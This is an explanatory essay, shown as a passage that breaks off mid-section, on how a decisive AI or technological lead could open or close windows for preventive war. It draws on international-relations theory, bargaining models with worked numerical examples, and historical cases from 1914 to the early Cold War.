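# How a large technological lead changes the window for preventive military action

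## What a window for preventive action is, and how a lead can move it

A preventive attack is meant to stop an adversary from becoming stronger, and is launched when that adversary is not about to attack. The attacker reasons that war now is better than war later, because force would work today but will at some point stop working. Political scientists call the time until then a window.

When one state pulls far ahead of the others in military technology, two windows can be open at once. The rival's window is the period when a lagging state could still use force to stop the leader's advantage from becoming decisive. The leader's window is the period when the leading state could still use force to stop others from catching up. The United States had a leader's window in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when it alone had atomic weapons and a practical means of delivering them and knew that the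 Soviet Union was working on both. Japan believed it had a rival's window in 1941, when it expected the United States to outbuild it within a few years. Both ideas have drawn new attention because some researchers expect advanced AI to shift the balance of power sharply towards whichever state develops it first.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its adversary is about to strike. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Jack Levy gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as a case of pre-emption and its later attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of prevention. Levy writes in *Preventive War* (2011) that states that pre-empt do not want a war but feel they have no choice, while states that act preventively want one soon because they fear a worse one later.

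Stephen Van Evera points out in *Causes of War* (1999) that better warning lowers the risk of a war that starts because each side hopes to strike first. It does not reduce the risk of a war that starts because power is shifting.

In a crisis, pre-emptive and preventive attacks can be hard to tell apart. An essay from the Carnegie Council notes that a government can rarely be sure whether an enemy is preparing to attack or taking precautions out of fear. Writers on AI also sometimes loosely call attacks "pre-emptive" when they would come long before any threat was imminent.

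### What a decisive lead would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Much of the strategic argument concerns the step from AGI to superintelligence, because AI that can do AI research might speed up its own improvement.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, and to keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a similar definition and stresses that foreign governments could act out of fear of such an advantage even if it turned out to be technically impossible.

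The main obstacle to a decisive advantage is the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A state that has it can make any attack on its survival ruinous for the attacker, however far behind it is in other respects. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes three ways to overcome this obstacle, any one of which would be enough: remove the victim's ability or will to order retaliation, keep its weapons from surviving the first strike, or prevent the damage those weapons would do on arrival. Whether AI could do any of these is disputed.

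### How the rival's window opens and closes

The rival's window opens when its government recognises the threat and can carry out an attack that would do enough damage to matter. The window closes when an attack would no longer stop the lead, or when the rival could no longer survive the leader's retaliation. The second condition would be met if the rival lost its secure second strike, because the leader could then retaliate without fearing the consequences.

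A made-up timeline shows how the dates interact. Suppose a lead becomes decisive in month 24. The rival recognises this in month 15 and needs 4 months to prepare an attack, so it could act from month 19 and has 5 usable months. In general:

usable months = closing month − (month of recognition + months of preparation)

If the result is zero or less, the rival never has a window. The table varies the numbers, which are illustrative and not forecasts.

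| Case | Recognition | Preparation | Closing | Usable months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Month 15 | 4 months | Month 24 | 5 |
| Lead grows faster | Month 15 | 4 months | Month 20 | 1 |
| Lead grows faster still | Month 15 | 4 months | Month 18 | None |
| Lead grows more slowly | Month 15 | 4 months | Month 30 | 11 |
| Rival notices sooner | Month 12 | 4 months | Month 24 | 8 |
| Rival notices late | Month 20 | 4 months | Month 24 | None |
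| Rival has plans ready | Month 15 | 1 month | Month 24 | 8 |
| Attack takes longer to prepare | Month 15 | 7 months | Month 24 | 2 |
| Leader protects its programme by month 21 | Month 15 | 4 months | Month 21 | 2 |
| Lead grows faster and alarms the rival sooner | Month 12 | 4 months | Month 20 | 4 |

Moving any one date by a month changes the window by a month, which is a lot when the window is only five months long. In the last row, faster progress shortens the window by four months, and earlier alarm lengthens it by three. A faster lead therefore shortens the window only to the extent that the rival's recognition lags behind it.

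The rival can also use the five months from month 15 to month 20 to negotiate. After that, it has to start preparing or it will not be ready in time. It could prepare while it negotiates, but a leader that detected the preparations might strike pre-emptively.

A successful attack may only postpone the problem. Levy says the time an adversary needs to rebuild is one of the key variables in any decision to strike, since a delay of a few years may not be worth the risk. In the timeline, an attack in month 20 that set the leader back by 6 months would move the decisive date from month 24 to month 30. The rival would then face the same choice again, but the leader would be more alert to an attack.

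Real governments would have to guess all of these dates. A rival that wrongly expected the lead to become decisive in month 20 would behave as if it had one month to act. Van Evera argues that a falsely perceived window is as dangerous as a real one.

The leader's window similarly runs from the point at which the leader could stop its rivals by force to the point at which they catch up or can protect themselves. If the leader reached AGI in month 24 and its nearest rival in month 30, the window would last at most six months. If the rival took until month 48, the window would last up to two years.

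### Theories of windows and declining power

These ideas are much older than the debate about AI. Levy's 1987 article traces the preventive motive to a state's expectations about how fast it will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win a war now with acceptable losses. Decline is relative, so a state whose own forces are growing can still have the motive if its adversary's are growing faster. A rival that is advancing in AI but falling further behind the leader is in this position.

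In a later essay, Levy adds that leaders who cannot tell how far a shift in power will go use its speed as a clue, and that a shift they believe to be permanent alarms them more than one they expect to pass. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought Germany's gains would be temporary, a belief that was critical to their choice of appeasement. Patell and Guest raise the same possibility for AI, where a rival that expects to catch up would need reassurance only until it does. Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own. According to an article in *Military Strategy Magazine*, in most historical cases states facing decline have instead responded with some form of counter-balancing, such as buying weapons and conscripting soldiers.

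Van Evera argues that war becomes more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. The declining side wants an early war and the rising side wants to wait, but Van Evera argues that the risk still increases because windows also damage diplomacy. The declining side doubts that the rising side will keep a bargain once it is stronger (the commitment problem), and both sides negotiate in a hurry. Windows can last for years or only weeks. In 1914 German leaders saw a three-year window before Russia completed its planned military build-up, and within it a window of a few weeks before Russia finished mobilising. Van Evera thinks real windows are scarce, however, and describes them as "common in perception, rare in reality" in the 2018 lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*.

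Levy and Van Evera disagree about whether both sides can have a preventive incentive at the same time. Van Evera argues that normally only one side does, because only the declining state gains by fighting early. Levy holds that both can if they measure power differently. In 1941, Japan feared for its position in its own region while the United States feared for its position in the world. A state leading in AI and its rival could be in a similar situation, with the rival afraid of what the lead will become and the leader afraid that it will not last. Van Evera does allow for something close to this when states expect the trend in power to reverse later.

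Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) presents a general theory, dynamic differentials theory, that centres on how differences in military, economic and potential power are changing. Older theories mostly compared the great powers at a single moment. The number of great powers also matters. When there are only two, a declining state has fewer allies to turn to and less reason to worry that a third power will profit while the two fight. Copeland's argument therefore implies that preventive war is more likely when there are two great powers than when there are several.

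Richard Ned Lebow has doubted that states behave this way since his 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* Levy replied that Lebow had looked mainly at moments when the military balance was favourable and less at the fear of losing ground, so his findings might reveal little about decline. In *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), Lebow examines significant uses of force between states since 1945 and finds serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Weaker parties started a significant share of the wars, and in many cases there is no evidence that the initiators tried to assess the balance of power.

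If Lebow is right, a calculation like the one in the table describes what a careful government would do, but many governments are not careful. This equally weakens the predictions that a state will attack because its window is closing and that it will hold back because it has little chance of winning. However, Lebow accepts that very large imbalances may discourage weak states from attacking strong ones, and an extreme lead in AI would be such an imbalance.

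### Four effects of a larger lead

A larger lead lowers the rival's chance of success if it attacks now. Levy uses this to explain why weaker states rarely start preventive wars against a stronger state whose advantage is growing, with Japan in 1941 as the important exception. Most preventive attackers have been stronger states that feared a rising weaker one, so the older theories fit the leader's window better than the rival's. A rival's chances do not depend on numbers alone. Dong Sun Lee, who studied fourteen power shifts among great powers, argues that the likelihood of war depends mainly on whether the declining state has a strategy of manoeuvre or one of attrition. The aim of an attack also matters, because a rival with no hope of winning a war might still be able to delay an AI programme.

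If the lead is also growing faster, the window closes sooner. AI may be unusual because a small initial lead could compound as each generation of systems helps to build the next. Pimpale contrasts a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, with a slow one lasting months or years. A fast takeoff might leave rivals no time to act. In a slow one, several projects might advance together and none might gain a large lead. Between these extremes, a faster takeoff shortens the window and makes a rival more anxious to act before it closes. Levy notes that a rapid shift in power leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation, and so makes a military response more likely.

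Pimpale describes frontier AI development as quite vulnerable at present to both physical and cyber attack. The leader could use part of its advantage to reduce that vulnerability, by improving its defences or by making its programme quicker to rebuild. The rival's window would then close before the lead became decisive, as in the row of the table where protection is in place by month 21. The work may add to the danger while it is under way, because a rival that can see protection coming has an earlier deadline for attacking.

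The leader becomes less hurried because rivals need longer to catch up. Levy (1987) argues that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent faces no immediate threat and has less incentive to attack. An exception is when the weaker side is about to cross an important threshold. Iraq was far from overtaking Israel when Israel struck its reactor, but an Iraqi bomb would have mattered regardless of the overall balance of power. AGI could be a similar threshold. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent such a monopoly.

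A larger lead can make preventive attack more or less likely, because its effects work in opposite directions. It lowers the rival's chance of success and often leaves it less time to act. But it also gives the rival more to lose by waiting, and on Levy's account the motive for war grows with the size of the expected shift. If the lead builds slowly and visibly while the leader's programme is still exposed, the rival has both a reason to attack and time to do it. If the same lead arrived in month 18 of the timeline, the rival would have no time to act on that reason.

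## Bargaining models: when a shift in power leads to war

A declining state may want to fight early, but the rising state, while it is still weak, should prefer almost any concession to being attacked. Formal bargaining models show when no concession would be enough to prevent war. They also combine the opposing effects of a larger lead in a single condition, so one can put in numbers and see which effect is stronger.

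### Why a bargain usually exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the waste of war with two people who have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so neither should accept less. Because fighting would cost them $40 in total, any split that gives each between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight.

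The same holds when the sides are unequal, so a large lead makes the deal lopsided but does not by itself cause a war. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, a fight is worth $70 to it on average and would cost the other side $10. The stronger side will insist on at least $70, and the weaker side does better by conceding that than by fighting.

Fearon concludes that an explanation of a war must show why the two sides could not reach or keep an agreement that both preferred to war, not just that one side expected to gain from fighting. One possible reason is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Another is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon finds a third explanation, that the disputed prize cannot be divided, less convincing.

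Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is trust. Two states that cannot divide a prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war and none of the destruction, but the loser would have no reason to hand the prize over. A decisive strategic advantage in AI looks like such a prize because only one state can hold it. On Powell's argument, the difficulty would be enforcing an agreement about who gets it or how the states share it.

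Powell also doubts that hidden information explains every war. In the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to try to satisfy him. As it learned more, it became more willing to fight, because it came to believe that no concession it could accept would be enough.

### How a shift in power destroys the bargain

A deal between a rising and a declining state has to cover the future as well as the present, but because of the commitment problem, the declining state cannot rely on the rising state's promises. Fearon writes that the declining state attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept", whereas in Levy's account leaders fear a worse war later. In Fearon's account, war can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other.

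Fearon gives Russia before 1914 as an example. Russia could have promised not to use its growing army to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, and all sides might have preferred that to war. But Russia would have had a strong incentive to break the promise once it was stronger, so there was no point in proposing it.

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to superintelligence. Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, for example by cutting trade or military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could not, by definition, be punished this way, so it would keep its earlier promises only out of goodwill.

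Powell shows why the speed of the shift matters. To compensate the declining state, the rising state can give up everything the two are currently dividing and promise part of what they will divide later. Its promises are believable only up to a limit, because once it is strong it will not accept less than it could win by fighting. In a slow shift, the declining state can obtain concessions gradually while it is still strong enough to insist on them, but in a fast shift it loses that strength before it has received most of them.

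### The condition for war

In the condition below, the rising state makes the demands, as in Fearon's model, and the cost of war is expressed as a share of everything at stake, as in Powell's.

The two states divide benefits worth 1 in each period. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war now and a chance q of winning one next period. War destroys a share d of all present and future benefits, and the winner takes the rest. The discount factor s is the value today of one unit of benefit next period, so all present and future benefits together are worth 1/(1 − s), or 10 if s is 0.9.

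If the declining state fights now, it can expect

p(1 − d)/(1 − s)

If it waits, the best offer it can receive this period is everything, which is worth 1. From next period on, the rising state will concede only enough to prevent an attack, so the declining state will get what a war would then be worth to it and no more. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + sq(1 − d)/(1 − s)

The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − s) and rearranging gives

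(p − sq)(1 − d) > 1 − s

Dividing the left side by the right gives the concession that the declining state would need this period to keep the peace, as a multiple of everything there is to concede. If this ratio is above 1, the rising state cannot concede enough.

The table works through four cases. In all of them s is 0.9, so the right side of the condition is 0.1.

| Case | p | q | d | Left side | Price of peace | Result |
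|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.328 | 3.28 | War |
| Same fall in ten equal steps (first step) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.069 | 0.69 | Peace |
| Rival already far behind | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.84 | Peace |
| Sudden fall, with nuclear retaliation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.82 | Peace |

To keep the peace in the sudden fall, the rising state would have to hand over more than three times what it has. If the same fall takes ten steps, it has to hand over 69% of the period's benefits at first, 40% by the last step and 8% from then on. The declining state ends up just as weak, but at no point would it have done better by fighting. Peace requires at least five equal steps, in which case the left side starts at 0.098. With four, it starts at 0.112 and there is war.

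A rival that is already far behind has little to gain from a war. When d is 0.2, a state whose present chance of winning is below 12.5% never attacks in this model, even if it expects to have no chance next period. At 15%, a slightly larger expected decline is enough to cause a war. If the rival expected to fall to 2% instead of 5%, the left side would be 0.106 and it would attack.

If a war would destroy four-fifths of what the two states are fighting over, a state has little to gain by fighting to keep its share. In the nuclear case, even a rival that expected to have no chance of winning next period would be exactly indifferent between fighting and waiting. This holds only if the rival believes its attack would lead to nuclear war. If it expected a limited response, it would assume a much lower d, and its situation would be closer to the first row of the table.

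The danger of a preventive attack by the rival is greatest when the leader's current lead is modest and the rival expects it to grow fast and by a large amount. A modest lead leaves the rival a real chance of success today, and the rival would lose more from such growth than the leader can make up for in time.

The condition also applies to the leader's window, with the leader as the declining state. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning now and expects a 50% chance once its rival catches up. If d is 0.2, the left side is 0.36. That value is higher than in the case of the rival's sudden fall, even though both states lose 40 percentage points, because the leader starts with a better chance of winning. This fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that states are more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If d is 0.8, the left side is 0.09, and the leader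 does not attack.

The peaceful results in the table are sensitive to how much the states care about the future and to who makes the offers. If the states care a little more about the future, so that s is 0.95, the right side halves to 0.05 and the condition for war holds in all four cases, though barely for the gradual fall (0.0504). In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps the savings from avoiding war even after it has become weak. The right side becomes 1 − s(1 − d), which at s = 0.9 is 0.28 for the first three cases and 0.82 for the nuclear one. All four results in the table then hold, whether s is 0.9 or 0.95. Real bargaining power probably lies between the two versions. The sudden fall leads to war in both, which makes it the most dependable of the four results.

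### What the model leaves out

The model has two states, and each acts as a single decision-maker that knows p, q and d exactly. They can divide and transfer everything they care about. They are neutral towards risk, so a 10% chance of losing everything is as bad as losing a tenth for certain. The winner of a war takes everything permanently. The shift in power comes from outside, and neither state can slow it.

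An attack that only delayed an AI programme would not fit this description. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider adding limited attacks to a model of how new weapons spread, but leave them out because states would launch them for the same reasons as a full war. A limited attack would presumably destroy less than a war, but the attacker might have to repeat it. The distinction matters more for AI, because the finding that peace holds when a rival is already far behind applies only to full war.

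The rising state may also be able to reduce the shift in power. Fearon notes that it can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. Similarly, in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed others compensating gains. A state leading in AI could slow its programme or share some of the benefits, if other states could check that it was doing so.

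Powell adds further ways in which costly fighting can become rational:

- **First strikes.** If attacking first improves a state's chances, then a state that holds back hands that advantage to its adversary. Pre-emptive war therefore has the same underlying cause as preventive war. For very patient states and d at 0.2, no peace is stable if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked.
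- **Domestic politics.** A faction in power may choose war if victory would help it to stay there, even when a settlement would leave the country as a whole better off.
- **The cost of deterrence.** A state that can deter its adversary may still prefer war if deterrence is very expensive and has no end in sight. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, in a letter about the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union.

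The last of these could matter in a long AI race, where neither side expects an attack but both have to keep spending to prevent one.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The model is better suited to comparing situations than to predicting what a given government will do.

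### Hidden programmes and uncertain breakthroughs

A government rarely knows how far a rival's programme has got. Delaney notes that satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs. Outsiders will know even less if developers start keeping their most advanced models to themselves, although spies inside the leading project could supply some of the missing information.

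Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, not from economic growth. If other states can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing. If the state can hide the investment, it may hope to complete the shift before the others can respond. Because they know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence. In a debate about the 2003 Iraq War on the blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake notes the lag between an investment and the strength it brings. A potential attacker has a window only because of that lag.

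A rival's threat to attack can deter a bid for AI dominance only if the rival can tell such a bid from ordinary commercial development. One reader of Delaney's essay expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a benign commercial product, with military uses that at first attract little notice. If so, the threat would deter very little, and the rival might recognise the danger only after its window to attack had closed.

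No one can be sure when, or whether, a breakthrough will come. In Bas and Coe's model, each state has some chance of acquiring a new weapon in every period. That chance depends on the state's technical ability and spying, and it stays the same or rises once the other state has the weapon. When only one state has the weapon, war is more likely if the shift in power that the other could cause by acquiring it is large, likely and durable. States act on what they expect, so they may attack to prevent a shift that would not have happened, or ignore one that does. Bas and Coe think the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet atomic bomb partly because it expected the bomb to take much longer than it did.

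The condition for war can account for such doubts. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of winning now. If the leader made a breakthrough next period, that chance would fall permanently to 10%; otherwise it would stay the same. With s at 0.9 and d at 0.2, the rival attacks if it believes the probability of a breakthrough is above about 21%.

Delaney thinks that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Another reader, who had spent some time investigating the question, puts the chance below 10%, mainly because a secure second strike is so hard to overcome. If the rival expected the leader to reach superintelligence next period, whether it attacked would depend on which estimate was right. With d at 0.8, the rival would not attack under either estimate, because even a breakthrough that was certain to happen would not be worth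 a war.

Bas and Coe also find that states are more likely to fight now if they expect a war later. Earlier bargaining models did not produce this result because power in them always shifted towards the same state. If one state gained an AI lead and others eventually caught up, power would shift towards that state and then back.

Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war is 50% now, will fall to 10% next period, and will return to 50% for good in the period after that. With s at 0.9 and d at 0.2, fighting now is worth 4 to the rival. If the rival were sure that the leader would never attack, waiting would be worth up to 4.24, and it would wait. But at the peak of its lead, the leader would face a decline of its own. War at that point would be worth 7.2 to the leader and waiting at most 6.4, so the leader would attack. Given that threat, waiting is worth no more than 1.72 to the rival, so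 it attacks now.

In this example, the rival attacks only because the leader will later have its own window to use force. Levy expects a temporary shift in power to alarm states less than a permanent one. That is true here only if the leader can convince the rival that it will not use force while it is ahead.

War can also break out before anyone has the new weapon. Bas and Coe find this more likely when one side has a better chance of getting the weapon and when both expect a war once one of them gets it. One of their historical examples is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which they argue that Maori tribes with newly acquired guns attacked tribes without guns partly to keep them from catching up.

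Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that is building a nuclear weapon while a second state has only imperfect information about its progress. Unless the two make a deal, the second state attacks only when the weapon seems imminent. Waiting avoids a war over a programme that might stall, but the second state may fail to notice the progress before the weapon is finished, or start a war over progress that has not happened. If governments treated AI in the same way, an attack would come late in the rival's window for preventive action, when a small error about the closing date could mean acting too late.

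In the Bas and Coe model, war does not occur once a state has a nuclear weapon, because its rival does better by making concessions. This may not hold for AI, because a lead could keep growing after AGI and give the rival a continuing reason to attack, whereas acquiring a first nuclear weapon is a single step.

Their model also implies that efforts to delay or better monitor a nuclear programme may encourage states to start one. This may be because a state feels safer in the early stages if others can see that it is far from finishing. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* applies the same warning to sabotage and missile defence, and adds that a policy that discourages one state may encourage another. Debs and Monteiro found that transparency keeps the peace when others can see a state's investments perfectly. Better but still imperfect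 monitoring of AI programmes might not have the same effect.

### Trade barriers and chip export controls

States can also reduce the risk of a preventive conflict by accepting a less profitable relationship. In a bargaining game designed to explain trade relations between the United States and China, a rising and a declining state share the gains from trade, and the declining state can start a preventive trade war while it still has the upper hand. Trade barriers reduce the gains for both states, but they also reduce what the winner of a trade war would get, so the rising state can prevent one with a smaller concession.

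If a trade war would cost the declining state very little, it starts one whatever the barriers. If a trade war would cost it a great deal, the two states can trade freely and remain at peace. In between, barriers can keep the peace if a trade war would be costly enough for the two states combined. This effect comes from the barriers that states expect in the future. Today's barriers have an ambiguous effect, since the two sides could remove them and then fight over a larger prize.

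On this account, trade barriers made cooperation easier before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Removing them enlarged the shared market and sped up China's rise, which made the trade war that began in 2018 more likely. The analogy with military force is loose, because a trade war destroys far less than a military one and does not threaten either state's survival.

Export controls on AI chips do more than ordinary trade barriers, because chips are a source of power as well as a traded good. Powell discusses bargaining over such goods, including Czechoslovakia in 1938, where a concession strengthens the other side in every later negotiation. States can keep bargaining if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes certain only if a single concession shifts it by a large amount, at least 25 percentage points when d is 0.2. A shipment of chips would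 rarely do this unless it took the buyer across a threshold such as AGI.

For a leader that fears losing its lead, export controls are a substitute for force. They slow the rival's progress, which makes a sudden decline in the leader's power more gradual. But they also make the rival fall behind faster. The rival in the second row of the table has an even chance of winning and is losing 4 percentage points per period. If controls raised that loss to 9 points, the left side of the condition would rise from 0.069 to 0.105, and the rival would attack. Controls also leave less trade for a war to disrupt, which lowers the cost of fighting for both sides.

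The net effect of controls on the risk of war therefore depends on which window is more dangerous at the time. Controls probably reduce the danger when the leader is tempted to attack a rival that is catching up, and increase it when the rival is falling behind but could still do serious damage. The leader could also offer to relax controls in return for restraint, which would both compensate the rival and slow its decline.

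## Historical cases: states facing a growing lead, and leaders afraid of losing one

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 each expected a rival to become much stronger within a few years, and each went to war. The Soviet Union faced an American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack. American officials debated a preventive war to protect their nuclear advantage and, a decade later, an attack to keep China from getting a bomb, but their presidents decided against both.

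Officials in all five cases made rough estimates of the quantities in the bargaining model, and several of these estimates were badly wrong.

### Germany in 1914

Germany had the most effective army in Europe in 1914, whereas a state losing an AI race would already be behind. German generals feared that Russia would overtake them. Russia's army was already larger, but it took weeks to assemble, and the German war plan relied on that delay. Most of the German army was to defeat France in about six weeks and then travel east by rail to fight the Russians.

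Russia was about to remove the delay in its mobilisation. Its Great Programme of 1914 would enlarge the peacetime army by roughly 40% by 1917, and Russia was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. German planners thought that Russia would then be able to mobilise almost as fast as Germany. That speed alone would have ruined the German plan, so Germany faced a cutoff in 1917 as well as the gradual growth of Russian power.

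In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was just as gloomy about Russia's growth. When he backed an Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June, he hoped that Russia would stay out. But he was more willing to risk war with Russia because he thought Germany would have a better chance in 1914 than in 1917.

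Once Russia began to mobilise, the time Germany had to act shrank from years to days, because each day it waited, more Russian troops reached the border before the campaign against France had begun. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Bethmann Hollweg later admitted in private that it had been, in a sense, a preventive war.

Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and used the crisis to try. Copeland treats the fear of decline as the main motive. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), divides responsibility among several governments. Some of the evidence is weak. Jagow wrote down his conversation with Moltke only after the war, when German officials had good reason to present the war as defensive.

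The timing suggests that fear of decline played a part. Germany's chances had been much better in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan and was facing revolution, but Germany did not attack. It is harder to say whether the fear was justified. Russia collapsed in 1917, the year its rearmament was due to be complete, but three years of war did much to cause the collapse.

### Japan in 1941

The United States had an economy more than five times the size of Japan's, but in 1941 it had only begun to turn this into military strength. In July 1940, Congress had passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised expanding the fleet by about 70%. Most of the new ships would enter service from 1943 onwards. Japan was no longer bound by the Washington Naval Treaty, but it could not build ships nearly as fast.

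Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to shrink quickly relative to the American one:

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the US fleet | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | – |
| 1942 | 65% | 5 points |
| 1943 | 50% | 15 points |
| 1944 | 30% | 20 points |

The Japanese navy believed it needed to be about 70% as strong as the American navy to defend the western Pacific. It forecast that it would meet that standard in 1941 and then fall permanently below it. But the ratio would fall by only five points in the first year, so the naval balance alone gave Japan no pressing reason to attack in December 1941 rather than some months later.

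In late July 1941, after Japan sent troops into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. It had enough in reserve for about two years, or less if it fought, so each month of waiting used up fuel it would need for a war. Japanese planners also wanted to move south during the winter, when a Soviet attack in Manchuria was least likely.

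Japan's leaders then set a deadline for diplomacy. On 6 September they agreed to complete preparations for war by late October while talks with the United States continued. They later extended the deadline to the end of November. The talks failed largely over American demands that Japan withdraw from China, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Few of these leaders expected to defeat the United States outright. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack, had warned in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation. Japan planned to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and hold out until the United States tired of the war or Germany won in Europe. This was unlikely to succeed,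 but more likely than defeating the United States.

In Levy's summary, Copeland argues that Japan fought a desperate preventive war because it expected to decline economically and militarily, and that Depression-era trade restrictions had fed this fear by threatening its access to resources. Other historians put more weight on Japan's own choices. It had been trying to conquer China since 1937, and the embargo was a response to its expansion. The army and navy competed for money and influence, and neither wanted to be the one to admit that it could not win.

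Historians also dispute whether President Roosevelt meant to cut off all of Japan's oil. Some argue that officials including Dean Acheson turned a partial restriction into a total one. If so, the United States shortened Japan's window for military action without Roosevelt having decided to do so. Either way, the restriction was intended to restrain Japan but gave it an earlier deadline for going to war.

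### The Soviet Union under the atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The American lead in 1945 looked more dramatic than the one Japan had feared, because the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons. It set out to build them. The historian Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes how Stalin set up a special committee two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and turned a small research effort into a crash programme. Soviet leaders planned to test a bomb, and so end the American monopoly, around the start of 1948. The first test came 20 months late, in August 1949, but still several years before the CIA thought it probable.

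Meanwhile, the Soviet Union strengthened its air defences against American bombers and reorganised its ground and air forces for large offensives. If war came, it intended to push the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. It could not have reached the American bomb programme, but it could threaten the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

Stalin also tried to make the monopoly useless in diplomacy. When foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more willing to compromise. But Stalin took a hard line on the post-war settlement because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. International talks on controlling atomic energy, including the American Baruch Plan, failed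 in the same period.

The Soviet Union had little reason to fight early. The Second World War had devastated it, and an attack could not have stopped the United States from producing more bombs. Above all, the Soviet position was about to improve, so the country gained by waiting.

Stalin faced the danger that Bas and Coe identify, that a state may use force at the peak of a temporary lead, but no one in Moscow seems to have been sure that the United States would do so. All the wartime allies demobilised to some extent, and Holloway finds little sign that people in the late 1940s expected a new world war soon.

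The lead was also less decisive than it looked. A committee of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Fragmentary evidence suggests that Soviet planners had concluded much the same by 1950.

Historians still disagree about how far the American nuclear monopoly restrained Stalin. He approved North Korea's plan to invade the South in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, which might suggest he had been waiting for his own bomb. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until 28 December 1949, so Stalin cannot have thought the nuclear balance had changed much.

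### The American debate on preventive war, 1945–54

In the same years, the United States was the leader and had a window for preventive war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that a number of senior officers wanted to use it, though they often said so cryptically. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the only safe course was to destroy an enemy's atomic forces before it could use them. In January 1947, General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat in a surprise attack.

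Later that year, the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States redefine aggression and keep its forces ready to strike before a potential enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs put brackets around these recommendations for President Truman to consider and told him the choice was political. The change would have blurred the line between prevention and pre-emption, because an enemy's preparations could have counted as the first act of war.

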